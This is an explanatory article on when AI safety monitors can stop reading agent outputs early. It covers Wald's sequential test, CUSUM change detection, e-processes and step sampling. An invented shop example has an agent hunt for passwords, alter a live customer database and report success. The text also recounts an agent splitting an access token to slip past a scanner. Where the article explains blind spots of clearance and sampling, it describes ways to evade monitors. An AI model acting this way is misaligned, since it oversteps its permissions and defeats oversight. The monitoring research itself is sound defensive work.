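# When a Safety Monitor May Stop Reading: Early-Stopping Rules for AI Outputs and Long Agent Trajectories

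## What it means for a monitor to stop early

A safety monitor is a model, a classifier or a person that inspects what an AI system writes or does and gives a verdict or a score. The system may be a chatbot, which produces a stream of text, or an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a file editor or a command line and receiving each result before its next step. An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results, and a prefix is the part of a trajectory from the start to a given point. Some trajectories have ten steps, while others go on for hours, days or even weeks, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. Reading long trajectories in full is expensive, so researchers and companies have looked for rules that let a monitor stop before the end or skip parts of the record.

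Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in an online shop's software. The agent takes ten steps. A monitor rates each step from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), taking the earlier steps into account.

| Step | What the agent does | Safety score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lists the project's files | 0.99 |
| 2 | Opens the code that calculates discounts | 0.98 |
| 3 | Runs the tests; one fails | 0.98 |
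| 4 | Edits the discount code | 0.96 |
| 5 | Runs the tests again; the test database lacks a column | 0.97 |
| 6 | Opens the script that adds the column | 0.97 |
| 7 | Runs the script on the test database, which refuses the password | 0.91 |
| 8 | Searches the developer's other files for passwords | 0.38 |
| 9 | Uses one of them to run the script on the live customer database | 0.04 |
| 10 | Reports that the job is done | 0.93 |

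The simplest way to turn these scores into a decision is to set a threshold and raise an alarm at the first score below it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies this rule. With a threshold of 0.5 the alarm comes at step 8, and with 0.2 it comes at step 9. Some monitors score suspicion instead, so they raise the alarm at the first score above the threshold. The example is invented but realistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains the permission system of the company's coding agent, lists attempted migrations against a production database among past incidents. It also describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other access tokens.

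### Why reading everything is costly

Computation is the most obvious resource that monitoring uses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) splits it into the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a monitor reads and the tokens that it writes. In a run of N messages of about ℓ tokens each, a monitor that looks at each message once, on its own, reads Nℓ tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole prefix before every verdict reads ℓ + 2ℓ + … + Nℓ = ℓN(N+1)/2 tokens. For 100 messages of 500 tokens, that is 50,000 tokens against about 2.5 million. Pramod and colleagues point out that monitors read less than this worst case in practice, partly because they need not give a verdict at every message. But a monitor that writes out its reasoning before it answers produces ten to a hundred times as many tokens as one that answers directly.

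Monitoring can also delay the agent. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that one call to a reasoning monitor takes about 33 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor, longer than any of the three agents in the comparison took for a turn. If the agent has to wait for a verdict at every step, a 200-step run takes nearly two hours longer.

Human attention is even scarcer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. It interprets this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and adds that scrutiny fades as a session gets longer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a further risk for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which is that people who tire of the prompts may turn the protection off altogether. False alarms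 use up the same limited attention, so Pramod and colleagues have the deployer decide how many to allow, and the monitor has to catch what it can within that limit.

### Alarm, clearance and partial coverage

"Early stopping" can name three different decisions, and the example shows how far apart they are.

An early alarm ends the review because the monitor has classified the run as unsafe. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor stops at step 8 and does not read steps 9 and 10.

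An early clearance ends the review because the part read so far looks safe. For example, a rule might clear any run whose first five scores all exceed 0.95. This run would pass, so the monitor would not read the search for passwords or the change to the customer database.

A monitor with partial coverage leaves some steps unread regardless of the scores it gives. If it reads every third step, it reads steps 1, 4, 7 and 10, and its lowest score is 0.91. Random sampling is also a form of partial coverage, as is a depth limit, which stops the monitor after a fixed number of tokens or steps. Coverage can also depend on the kind of action. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without calling the classifier, and Codex's reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent normally works.

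Early clearance and a depth limit both leave the end of the run unread, but they stop the monitor for different reasons. Early clearance relies on evidence from the prefix, however weak, whereas a depth limit of six steps would have stopped the monitor at step 6 even if the scores had been getting worse. A monitor stopped by that limit can report only "no alarm in the first six steps". If the system then carries on as though the run were safe, it is treating the depth limit as a clearance.

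### Why clearance is harder than alarm

A trajectory counts as unsafe if any of its steps is unsafe. Once a monitor has correctly identified one unsafe step, nothing the agent does later can change the verdict. If the first k steps are all safe, the verdict depends entirely on the steps after k, which the monitor has not read.

This asymmetry has long been known in runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary. A prefix is bad if every possible continuation violates the rule, good if every possible continuation satisfies it, and inconclusive otherwise. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up in some bad prefix. "No step is ever unsafe" is such a rule. It has no good prefixes unless something restricts what the system can do next, because an unsafe step can follow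 any safe beginning. A monitor of a safety property can therefore report only "violated" or "inconclusive", as *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) puts it.

That theory mostly concerns systems that run forever. An agent's run ends, and the monitor can then change "nothing found so far" to "nothing found". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this distinction in a checker for tool calls. The checker blocks the first action that would break a rule beyond repair, and it marks unbroken rules as "active" until the run ends.

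Let h be the chance that a step is the first unsafe one, given that every step before it was safe, and suppose for simplicity that h is the same at every step. If a monitor clears a run with n steps unread, the chance that the run turns unsafe is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, which is about 18% when h is one in a thousand and n is 200. This chance does not depend on how many clean steps the monitor has already read, so under this assumption a clean beginning does not lower the risk in the remaining steps. A clean beginning would be evidence of lower risk if some agents or tasks were more prone to unsafe steps and likely to show it early. Whether runs differ in this way is an empirical question that cannot be settled by arithmetic alone.

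A monitor can also soundly clear a system because of limits on what it can still do, regardless of how well it has behaved so far. Bollig gives the example of a system that can no longer produce an error after a certain event, so a monitor that detects the event can confirm safety at once. The same would apply to the coding agent if a developer removed its access to the network and every password after step 5.

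An early alarm can also be wrong, because monitors make mistakes and one bad step is enough to make the run unsafe only if the step really is bad. Harm may come instead from a combination of steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI reports that a scanner blocked one of its agents because a command contained an access token; the agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and put them together only when the program ran. The argument for early alarm still holds if "unsafe" means unsafe given everything that came before, but the monitor then has to keep track of the earlier steps, which has the drawbacks described above. The problem is worse for early clearance, because a fragment that looked harmless at step 3 can become part of something harmful at step 90.

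Some rules are not safety properties. Xiao and colleagues discuss requirements of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow". For example, an agent that switches off backups for a test may be required to switch them on again. It breaks this rule only if the run ends before it has done so. For rules like this, a monitor cannot decide that the rule has been broken or satisfied until the run ends.

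### The contrast with predicting a correct answer

A separate line of research uses early stopping to save computation on reasoning that has already reached a correct answer, or on work that is going to fail. In these cases, early steps do help predict the outcome. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trains a small classifier on a model's hidden states (its internal activations) to predict, partway through a stretch of reasoning, whether the coming answer will be correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does something similar 48 tokens into the reasoning. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses a more direct method. It cuts the reasoning off after a set number of tokens, asks the model for its answer, and uses such provisional answers to decide whether more reasoning is worth the extra computation. For coding agents, *StopLoss* (2026)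 labels short windows of past runs with the final test result and trains a monitor to stop new runs that look likely to fail.

These methods can work because all the steps lead towards one outcome. A model that misreads the problem in its first paragraph usually gets the answer wrong, and a half-finished solution already contains a guess that one can ask for. Misconduct often has no such half-finished form, and its cause may not exist yet when the monitor stops. Pramod and colleagues use test runs in which a tool returns a text with a planted malicious instruction. Everything before that text is benign by construction, so even a perfect monitor would find nothing there. In the shop example, the trouble starts with a refused password at step 7.

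The mistakes also have different consequences. Stopping a promising run by mistake wastes the work, while clearing a dangerous one lets the harm continue unmonitored. Some studies use one term for both problems. Schirmer and colleagues, for example, count a wrong answer to a mathematics problem as an "unsafe" output, alongside toxic or malicious text. A good result on mathematics problems is weak evidence about how well a monitor handles toxic or malicious text.

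### Onset, errors and delay

Onset is the first token or step at which the output or conduct becomes unsafe. Finding it takes judgement. In the shop example, one reviewer would say step 8, where the agent looks for passwords nobody gave it, and another step 9, where it uses one.

On longer runs, the choice can move the onset by many messages. In one example from Pramod and colleagues, a user leads an agent through a phishing attack in small requests over 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts the deceptive email at message 14, but this does not count as an onset in their scheme because the agent has not yet committed to using it. The evidence onset is message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The goal onset is message 67, when it commits to the user's real goal of mailing stolen financial data to an outside address. The execution onset is message 68, when it sends the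 data.

The false alarm rate is the share of safe trajectories that the monitor flags, and the missed-detection rate is the share of unsafe trajectories that it never flags. The threshold rule flags a trajectory if any score falls below the threshold, so raising the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms.

Both rates here count whole trajectories, while Anthropic's published error rates for Claude Code count single actions. Per-step rates can look deceptively small. If a monitor wrongly flags one safe step in 200, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 63% of safe trajectories that are 200 steps long.

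A monitor can miss an unsafe step by reading it and scoring it as safe, or by never reading it. A better model may prevent the first kind of miss, but it can't prevent the second, which is the kind that early clearance and partial coverage add.

Detection delay is how much the system produces before a correct alarm, but papers measure it differently. Schirmer and colleagues divide the step of the alarm by the length of the whole run. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) counts the steps from the onset to the alarm, and the count is negative if the alarm came first. If the onset in the shop example is step 8, an alarm at step 9 has a delay of 0.9 by the first measure and one step by the second. If a monitor instead flags step 2, where the agent has only opened a file, Schirmer and colleagues' measure still records a correct alarm, with a delay of only 0.2, because the run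 is unsafe. *StepShield* gives a delay of minus six steps and treats the flag as a false alarm. Pramod and colleagues also give the flag no credit, because they accept a first flag only between the evidence onset and the execution onset.

All the delay averages leave out the runs that the monitor missed, so a monitor with a depth limit of 20 steps can have a short average delay because it never catches anything that begins after step 20.

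### Review during the run and review afterwards

A monitor can work while the agent is running or review the record afterwards. The same software can often do both. Xiao and colleagues, for example, use one checker to block actions and to grade old runs. Only monitoring during the run can prevent harm, because a later review can only discover harm that has already happened. Pramod and colleagues note that stolen data cannot be taken back by then.

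In live review, the last chance to intervene often matters more than the onset of the risk. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each unsafe run: the step at which the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. In the shop example, the risk becomes visible at step 8, and step 9 is both the violation and the last chance to intervene. The paper's monitor judges each action before it executes, so it could still stop the agent at step 9. A monitor that waits for the tool's result would raise the alarm only after the database had changed.

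Live review is also harder than reviewing a complete record, where the reviewer can work backwards from the damage and see how a doubtful step turned out. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) stresses that a live monitor, by contrast, may have to interrupt before the conclusion or the action exists.

The consequences of stopping early depend on whether the monitor reads during the run or after it. After the run, an early alarm saves only reading time, and someone can reopen the review after an early clearance if a customer complains. During the run, an alarm at step 8 keeps the agent away from the customer database, and a clearance at step 5 lets the agent continue unmonitored.

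## The theory of stopping once the evidence is strong enough

The classical rule for ending a review early came out of weapons testing. A US Navy captain complained to the statistician Allen Wallis that trials of a fixed size could be wasteful, because an experienced officer would often see after a few hundred rounds which of two methods was better. Wallis and Milton Friedman could not find a rule to replace the officer's judgment, so they took the problem to Abraham Wald. His answer was the sequential probability ratio test, which he presented in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

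### Wald's test

The test decides between two hypotheses, and whoever runs it must know in advance how probable each possible observation is under both. For a safety monitor, the hypotheses are that the run is safe and that it is unsafe, and the observations x₁, x₂, … are the monitor's verdicts on the steps. After step t the monitor computes the likelihood ratio

Λₜ = p₁(x₁)/p₀(x₁) × p₁(x₂)/p₀(x₂) × … × p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ),

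where p₁ is the probability of a verdict in an unsafe run and p₀ its probability in a safe one. A ratio of 10 means that the verdicts so far are ten times as probable if the run is unsafe.

In Wald's test, the monitor compares this ratio with two boundaries, B (above 1) and A (below 1). It raises an alarm and stops if Λₜ is at least B, clears the run and stops if Λₜ is at most A, and otherwise reads the next step.

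To see where the boundaries should go, take all the sequences of verdicts that end in an alarm. Each of them is at least B times as probable in an unsafe run as in a safe one, so the total chance of an alarm is also at least B times as high in an unsafe run. If α is the false alarm rate and β the missed-detection rate, this means that 1 − β ≥ Bα. The same argument for clearances gives β ≤ A(1 − α). A set of MIT lecture notes, *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), proves both bounds in this way. Wald treated them as equalities, which gives the usual formulas:

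B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α).

These formulas would be exact if the ratio always landed on a boundary. Usually it jumps past, which statisticians call overshoot, so the real error rates differ from the targets. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, state that the formulas still guarantee a false alarm rate of at most α/(1 − β), a missed-detection rate of at most β/(1 − α), and a sum of the two no greater than α + β. With both targets at 5%, neither rate can exceed about 5.3%. A deployer who needs each target to hold strictly can use B = 1/α and A = β instead, which makes reviews slightly longer.

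Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that any test whose two error rates are no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average, on both safe and unsafe runs. The MIT notes call the result unexpectedly strong, since one might expect that another test could use fewer observations on safe runs by using more on unsafe ones.

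*Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Skibinsky, 1963) states the theorem's conditions in full. The observations must be independent and must all follow the same distribution, which must be one of two that the tester specified beforehand. A monitor that rereads the whole prefix before each verdict can violate the independence condition, because one suspicious step can affect every later score. The common-distribution condition matters most here.

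### Clearing a run after 15 steps

Suppose a monitor either flags a step or passes it. It flags each step with probability 0.02 in a safe run and 0.20 in an unsafe run. If the deployer raised an alarm at the first flag, 98% of safe runs with 200 steps would trigger a false alarm. The deployer instead uses Wald's test and sets both target error rates at 5%, so B = 0.95/0.05 = 19 and A = 1/19.

Natural logarithms let us add instead of multiply, which is easier. The boundaries become +2.94 and −2.94. A flagged step adds ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.303 to the running total, and an unflagged step adds ln(0.80/0.98) = −0.203.

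Two flags within the first ten steps are enough for an alarm, but one is not. With no flags, the total is −2.84 after 14 steps and passes the lower boundary at step 15, when it reaches −3.04. The monitor then clears the run and stops reading. A single flag before that point would postpone the clearance to step 27.

If the assumptions hold, the test has a false alarm rate of about 2.3% and a missed-detection rate of about 4.7%, calculated by adding up the probabilities of all the possible sequences. The monitor reads 19 steps on average when the run is safe and 12 when it is unsafe. A monitor that always read the same number of steps and then counted the flags would need to read 30 to bring both error rates below 5%.

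If the misbehaviour starts at step 16, the agent behaves safely for the first 15 steps. The monitor flags each of those steps with probability 0.02, so the chance that it flags none of them is 0.98¹⁵, or 74%. The monitor therefore clears at least 74% of these runs just before the misbehaviour begins, without reading a single unsafe step, whereas the deployer had asked for 5%. If the misbehaviour starts at step 51, the share is 96%.

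The condition that all steps share a common distribution has failed. In Wald's test, "unsafe" means unsafe from the first step, with a flag probability of 0.20 at every step. Fifteen unflagged steps are strong evidence against such a run, because only 3.5% of them would go that long without a flag. But they are no evidence against a run that becomes unsafe at step 16, because it looks the same as a safe run until then.

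Choosing better boundaries does not solve this problem. Suppose a stopping rule of any kind clears a share c of safe runs by step k. If runs that go wrong after step k look just like safe runs until then, the rule clears the same share c of them. A monitor that clears more safe runs early therefore also misses more late misbehaviour.

The deployer could still meet a 5% target across all unsafe runs if late onset were rare enough. In the example, misbehavior could start after step 15 in at most about 7% of unsafe runs, even if the monitor caught all the others. To find out whether late onset is that rare, the deployer needs data on when agents start to misbehave.

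Wald's conditions fit a different monitoring problem much better. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many times to query language models about a single item whose true label is fixed, such as whether one action by an agent is safe enough to take. When each answer carries only weak evidence, the best plan that fixes the number of queries in advance uses four times as many queries as the best sequential plan. This saving depends on the answers being wrong independently. If a model misreads the action in the same way every time, asking it again adds very little. Wald's test is therefore a reasonable way to decide how many times to query models about one step, but a poor way to decide how many steps to read.

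### Change detection

Late onset is an old problem in quality control, where a machine works properly for hours and then drifts. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a procedure for it called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It uses the same running total as Wald's test with two alterations. A negative total counts as zero when the next step comes, and there is no lower boundary, so the monitor never clears a run. In logarithms, the rule that Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give is

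Sₜ = max(Sₜ₋₁, 0) + ln(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)),

with an alarm as soon as Sₜ reaches a chosen boundary.

Suppose Wald's ratio were computed separately for each step so far, using only the verdicts from that step onwards. Because of the reset, CUSUM tracks the largest of these ratios. It therefore tests whether the run has looked unsafe from some step onwards, and clean steps before that step do not count in the agent's favour.

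In the example, 15 unflagged steps leave the CUSUM total at zero, where it started. The upper boundary is still 19, or 2.94 in logarithms. The steps become unsafe at step 16, and the monitor then flags one in five. Two flags within ten steps are enough for an alarm. On average the monitor reads about 11 unsafe steps before it raises the alarm, at around step 26. Wald's test would usually have stopped at step 15.

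Wald's test ends a safe run of 200 steps after about 19 steps on average, whereas CUSUM reads all 200 unless it raises a false alarm. Randomly sampling steps would reduce the reading, but it would also leave the monitor with less evidence.

The other drawback is false alarms. Because clean steps have no lasting effect, two mistaken flags close together will trigger an alarm at any point in a run, however well the agent has behaved. With the boundary at 19, the first false alarm comes after about 350 safe steps on average, and the monitor raises a false alarm in about 43% of safe 200-step runs.

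The change-detection literature mostly measures false alarms in the first of these two ways. The average number of safe steps before an alarm is called the average run length. Its reciprocal is called the "false alarm rate", which is different from the share of safe runs flagged. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) justifies this choice on the grounds that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the onset is unknown but not random. The choice makes sense for a factory line that runs indefinitely. For an agent whose runs end, the share of safe runs flagged is well defined and is usually what the deployer cares about, so even a long average run length needs to be converted to that share before anyone relies on it.

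CUSUM has an optimality theorem too. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that simple rules of this type come close to the best possible when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal. Among all procedures with the same average run length, CUSUM has the smallest average delay for the least favourable onset and the least favourable observations before it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls this worst-case measure pessimistic, but according to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), no procedure has the shortest average delay for every onset at once.

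All of this assumes that once misbehaviour begins, it continues until the monitor detects it, but an agent run may end before then. If a 200-step run turns unsafe at step 190, the monitor has only 11 unsafe steps to read. CUSUM with a boundary of 19, starting from a total of zero, catches about 67% of such runs.

Misbehaviour can also be brief. In the online-shop example, only steps 8 and 9 are unsafe. A monitor that flags unsafe steps with probability 0.20 flags both of them 4% of the time. Otherwise, CUSUM can reach the boundary only if the monitor also flags a nearby safe step. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes the general point that the usual delay criteria may not suit temporary changes, for which a late detection can be as bad as none. For a short violation, the monitor's accuracy on a single step matters far more than how it combines evidence across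 steps.

### Checking after every step

A monitor that can raise an alarm after every step has many chances to raise a false one. This is a serious problem with ordinary significance tests, because a researcher who keeps collecting data and retesting until the result is significant will find effects that don't exist. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) use a betting game to explain a way to avoid this problem.

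A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the run is safe. Before each step, the sceptic buys a ticket whose average payout, if the run is safe, is no more than its price. In the running example, a ticket costing 1 could pay 10 if the monitor flags the step and 0.816 if it does not. This is a fair bet in a safe run, because 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 ≈ 1. The sceptic puts all the money into each new ticket, so each step multiplies the total by that ticket's payout. The total equals Wald's likelihood ratio. After 15 unflagged steps, the sceptic has about 0.05 left.

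An e-process generalises the sceptic's money. It is a running score that is never negative and whose average over safe runs is at most 1 under any stopping rule. The observations need not be independent. "Safe" can also cover many distributions. Ramdas and colleagues then picture a separate game against each one, and the e-process records the least money the sceptic holds in any of them.

In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if the run is safe, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the sceptic starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20. If more than 5% of safe runs got that far, the sceptic's average money at the end would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible because fair bets cannot raise the average above the starting amount. So a monitor that raises an alarm when the score reaches 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, even if it checks after every step and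 does not know how long the run will be.

Ville's bound is a little loose, again because of overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas tighten it by making each bet as large as possible without letting the score jump past the boundary, so alarms come no later and sometimes sooner. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the boundary can be lower than 1/α if the monitor commits to a maximum number of steps in advance. A monitor could do this for an agent with a fixed step limit, but the guarantee might no longer hold if the run went past that limit.

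A single e-process that starts at step 1 is still slow to detect a run that turns unsafe late. Over 100 safe steps, the logarithm of the sceptic's money falls on average to about −15.3. If the run then turns unsafe, the sceptic has to recover that loss first, so reaching 20 units takes about 61 unsafe steps instead of about 10 from a fresh start. Shin and colleagues propose letting a new sceptic join at every step with one unit of money. CUSUM tracks the money of the richest sceptic.

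The deployer can also use Ville's inequality to fix CUSUM's false alarms. A run of 200 steps has 200 sceptics, and if the run is safe, each has at most a 1 in 4,000 chance of ever reaching 4,000. The chance that any of them does is at most 200/4,000, or 5%. Raising the boundary from 19 to 4,000 therefore limits false alarms to the rate that Wald's test was supposed to deliver.

| On runs of 200 steps | Wald's test | CUSUM, boundary 19 | CUSUM, boundary 4,000 |
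| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps read if the run is safe | About 19 on average | All, unless it raises a false alarm | All, unless it raises a false alarm |
| Safe runs flagged | About 2% | About 43% | At most 5% |
| Onset at step 16 | Misses at least 74% | Alarm after about 11 unsafe steps | Alarm after about 28 unsafe steps |
| Onset at step 190 | Misses nearly all | Catches about 67% | Catches about 11% |

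The monitor in the right-hand column reads every step and rarely raises a false alarm, but the last row shows that it misses almost nine in ten of the runs that go wrong near the end, because 11 steps seldom contain enough flags. These figures come from one invented pair of flag probabilities, and a monitor that separated safe from unsafe steps more sharply would do better.

The problem is worse for runs with no length limit, because the 5% must be divided among an unlimited number of sceptics, so later ones must start with less money. Shin and colleagues note that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the onset time.

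Ville's inequality does not limit misses, because it applies only to safe runs. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. A low score does not justify clearing a run either. Ramdas and colleagues note that Wald's tests allow the tester to eventually accept the hypothesis, whereas in theirs the tester either rejects it or does not yet have enough evidence to reject it. A monitor built on an e-process that tests the hypothesis that a run is safe can therefore stop early only by raising an alarm.

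In a footnote, *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), whose main method controls false alarms, suggests betting instead against the claim that the run is unsafe. A large score would then justify clearing the run, with a limit on the rate of misses. But the claim now has to include runs that turn unsafe late, and a clean beginning can't rule those out. If the monitor must miss no more than 5% of unsafe runs, whenever they turn unsafe, and late-onset runs look like safe ones until they turn, it can clear at most 5% of safe runs before the last step. A guarantee averaged over past unsafe runs is easier to meet and lets the monitor clear many more runs early, but it can hold even if the monitor misses most of the few that turned unsafe late.

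## The theory of sampling steps and limiting depth

A monitor that cannot read every step can choose which steps to read without using the scores. A clean beginning then does not affect how much of the ending it reads, and its effectiveness depends on which steps it chooses.

In the online-shop example, steps 8 and 9 out of ten are unsafe. If the monitor reads three steps drawn at random, there are 120 possible draws, and 56 of them avoid both unsafe steps. The monitor therefore reads at least one unsafe step with probability 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. If it reads only the first three steps, it always misses both unsafe steps.

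In general, if m of a run's n steps are unsafe and the monitor reads k steps at random, it reads at least one unsafe step with probability

1 − C(n−m, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With 200 steps and a budget of 50, the probability is 25% if one step is unsafe, 44% if two are, 77% if five are and 95% if ten are. To reach 95% when five steps are unsafe, the monitor would have to read 90 steps. When only one is unsafe, it would have to read 190, which is hardly sampling any more.

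### Different ways to spend the same budget

The table compares several ways to read 50 of 200 steps. For now, assume that the monitor recognises every unsafe step it reads and that unsafe steps are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range given. The blocks start at steps 1, 41, 81, 121 and 161.

| Steps read | Catches one unsafe step | Catches one unsafe step after step 50 | Catches a burst of five in a row | Reads both of two neighbouring steps |
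| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first 50 | 25% | 0% | 26% | 25% |
| 50 at random | 25% | 25% | 77% | 6% |
| Five blocks of ten | 25% | 20% | 34% | 23% |
| One at random from every four | 25% | 25% | 94% | 2% |

Every rule scores 25% in the first column because every rule reads a quarter of the run. So if a run contains one unsafe step that is equally likely to be anywhere, a depth limit does as well on average as random sampling. The depth limit catches the step only when it falls in the first quarter, so it beats random sampling if that happens more than a quarter of the time.

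The difference grows when misbehaviour continues once it has begun. If the last 20 of the 200 steps are all unsafe, 50 random steps include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, while a depth limit of 50 still catches none. A fixed limit of 50 steps also covers a smaller share of a longer run, falling from 25% of 200 steps to 5% of 1,000 and 0.5% of 10,000. If only one step is unsafe, 50 random steps also become less likely to include it as the run gets longer. But if 5% of the steps are unsafe, 50 random steps include at least one about 92% of the time, however long the run is.

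Blocks are bad at catching short bursts, which can fit entirely inside one of the 30-step gaps. With these starting points the monitor also never reads the last 30 steps, although a random starting point would fix that. Reading exactly every fourth step would catch any burst of four or more, but anyone who knew the schedule could avoid detection by using single steps between the ones the monitor reads. Reading one random step from every group of four is slightly less certain to catch those bursts but much harder to predict.

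Blocks do have the one advantage of providing context, which a monitor often needs to judge a step. A block of ten supplies at least the recent context for most of its steps without extra reading. If the monitor instead samples 50 steps at random and needs everything before each one, it has to read nearly the whole run, because the last chosen step falls at about step 197 on average. Sampling this way still reduces the number of verdicts, which matters if each verdict takes a long stretch of written reasoning, but it saves very little reading.

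The remaining option is to read every high-stakes action and sample the rest. Suppose 20 of the 200 steps are high-stakes, such as deleting data or using a credential. The monitor reads all 20 and spends its other 30 reads on a random sample of the remaining 180 steps. It is certain to catch an unsafe high-stakes step, and it catches any other unsafe step with probability 30/180, or 17%. If there is one unsafe step, this option is more likely to catch it than plain random sampling when the chance that the step is high-stakes exceeds 10%, the share of high-stakes steps in the run.

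The case for the high-stakes rule is stronger when harms differ in size. Suppose an unsafe high-stakes step does ten units of harm if the monitor doesn't read it, and any other unsafe step does one. Under plain random sampling, an unsafe step in the worst place does 7.5 units of harm on average. Under the high-stakes rule it does 0.83, and no other way of dividing the 50 reads brings that below 0.82.

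This depends on sorting the actions correctly before reading them. In the shop example, any sensible list of actions to check would include step 9, which changes the live customer database. But it could leave out step 8, which only searches files. Claude Code's classifier, for example, does not check file searches. A monitor using such a list would probably catch the violation at step 9 but miss the warning at step 8.

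### Steps that the monitor reads and misjudges

Real monitors miss some of the unsafe steps they read. If there is one unsafe step, a monitor that reads a quarter of the steps and recognises half of the unsafe ones it reads has a 12.5% chance of catching it. If there are five, the same monitor has a 49% chance of catching at least one, compared with 77% for a monitor that recognises every unsafe step it reads. The 49% figure assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If it misunderstands the same trick in the same way every time, reading more than one of the unsafe steps doesn't help, and the chance falls to 38%.

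A monitor's chance of catching a single unsafe step is the share of steps it reads multiplied by the share of unsafe steps it recognises, so a weak monitor can beat a strong one by reading more. In a 200-step trajectory, a monitor that recognises 30% of unsafe steps and reads every step catches a single unsafe step 30% of the time, while one that recognises 90% but reads only 50 steps catches it 22.5% of the time. This is one reason to run a monitor that uses little compute over every step before calling one that uses more.

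Accuracy may depend on how much of the run the monitor sees. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs that go wrong without an attacker, cut unsafe runs off just after their first risky action and mixed them with 400 beginnings of safe runs. The best model's average F1, a score out of 100 that drops with both misses and false alarms, was 64 on these prefixes and 80 on complete trajectories. The models leaned strongly towards answering "safe". Every unsafe prefix included the risky action, so the models missed unsafe runs because they misjudged what they read. On a separate set of 60 reconstructed real runs, two specialised safety classifiers did not correctly flag any of the 30 unsafe ones, a failure that no sampling rule would fix.

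Sampling reduces false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one safe step in 200 would flag 63% of safe 200-step runs if it read every step, but only 22% if it read 50.

Harm that only appears when steps are combined is much harder to catch by sampling. For example, OpenAI's agent split an access token into two fragments. If the monitor needs to see both fragments, a random sample of 50 steps out of 200 includes them only 6% of the time. Sampling the 50 steps in blocks of ten raises this to 23% if the fragments are next to each other, but most of that advantage disappears if they are far apart. The monitor can improve its odds by reading more when a sampled step looks odd, instead of just passing or failing that step. If either fragment is odd enough to make it read the whole run, the chance of seeing both rises from 6% to 44%.

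### Sampling whole trajectories

A deployer with a million runs can estimate how many are unsafe by drawing whole trajectories at random. Suppose reviewers read 300 from start to finish and find nothing unsafe. If the true share of unsafe runs were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The deployer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of runs are unsafe. When every sampled trajectory is clean, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

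A rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 unsafe runs in the million, none of which the reviewers have found. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, they would need to review about 30,000 trajectories and find none unsafe.

The 1% bound also assumes that reviewers catch every unsafe run they sample. If they recognise only half of the unsafe runs they read, the bound doubles to 2%. If they read 50 random steps of each 200-step run, and each unsafe run contains only one unsafe step, the bound is 4%. If they read only the first 50 steps of each run, the 1% bound applies only to runs that turn unsafe within those steps, and there is no bound on runs that turn unsafe later.

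With a fixed amount of reading, it can still make sense to read more runs less thoroughly. A budget of 15,000 steps covers 75 complete trajectories of 200 steps, or 50 random steps from each of 300 trajectories. If the monitor finds no unsafe steps, and unsafe runs contain only one each, both methods give almost the same upper bound on the share of unsafe runs, about 4%. If unsafe runs contain five unsafe steps, complete readings still give 4%, while partial readings give 1.3%. This comparison ignores the extra reading needed for context, which favours complete readings.

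The same method can check an early-clearance rule. The deployer has someone read a random sample of the cleared runs to the end, which gives a direct estimate of how many went wrong after clearance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a similar check for an AI auditor that reviews another model's work. A hidden random review of outputs that the auditor did not flag lets whoever runs the system see errors that the auditor missed.

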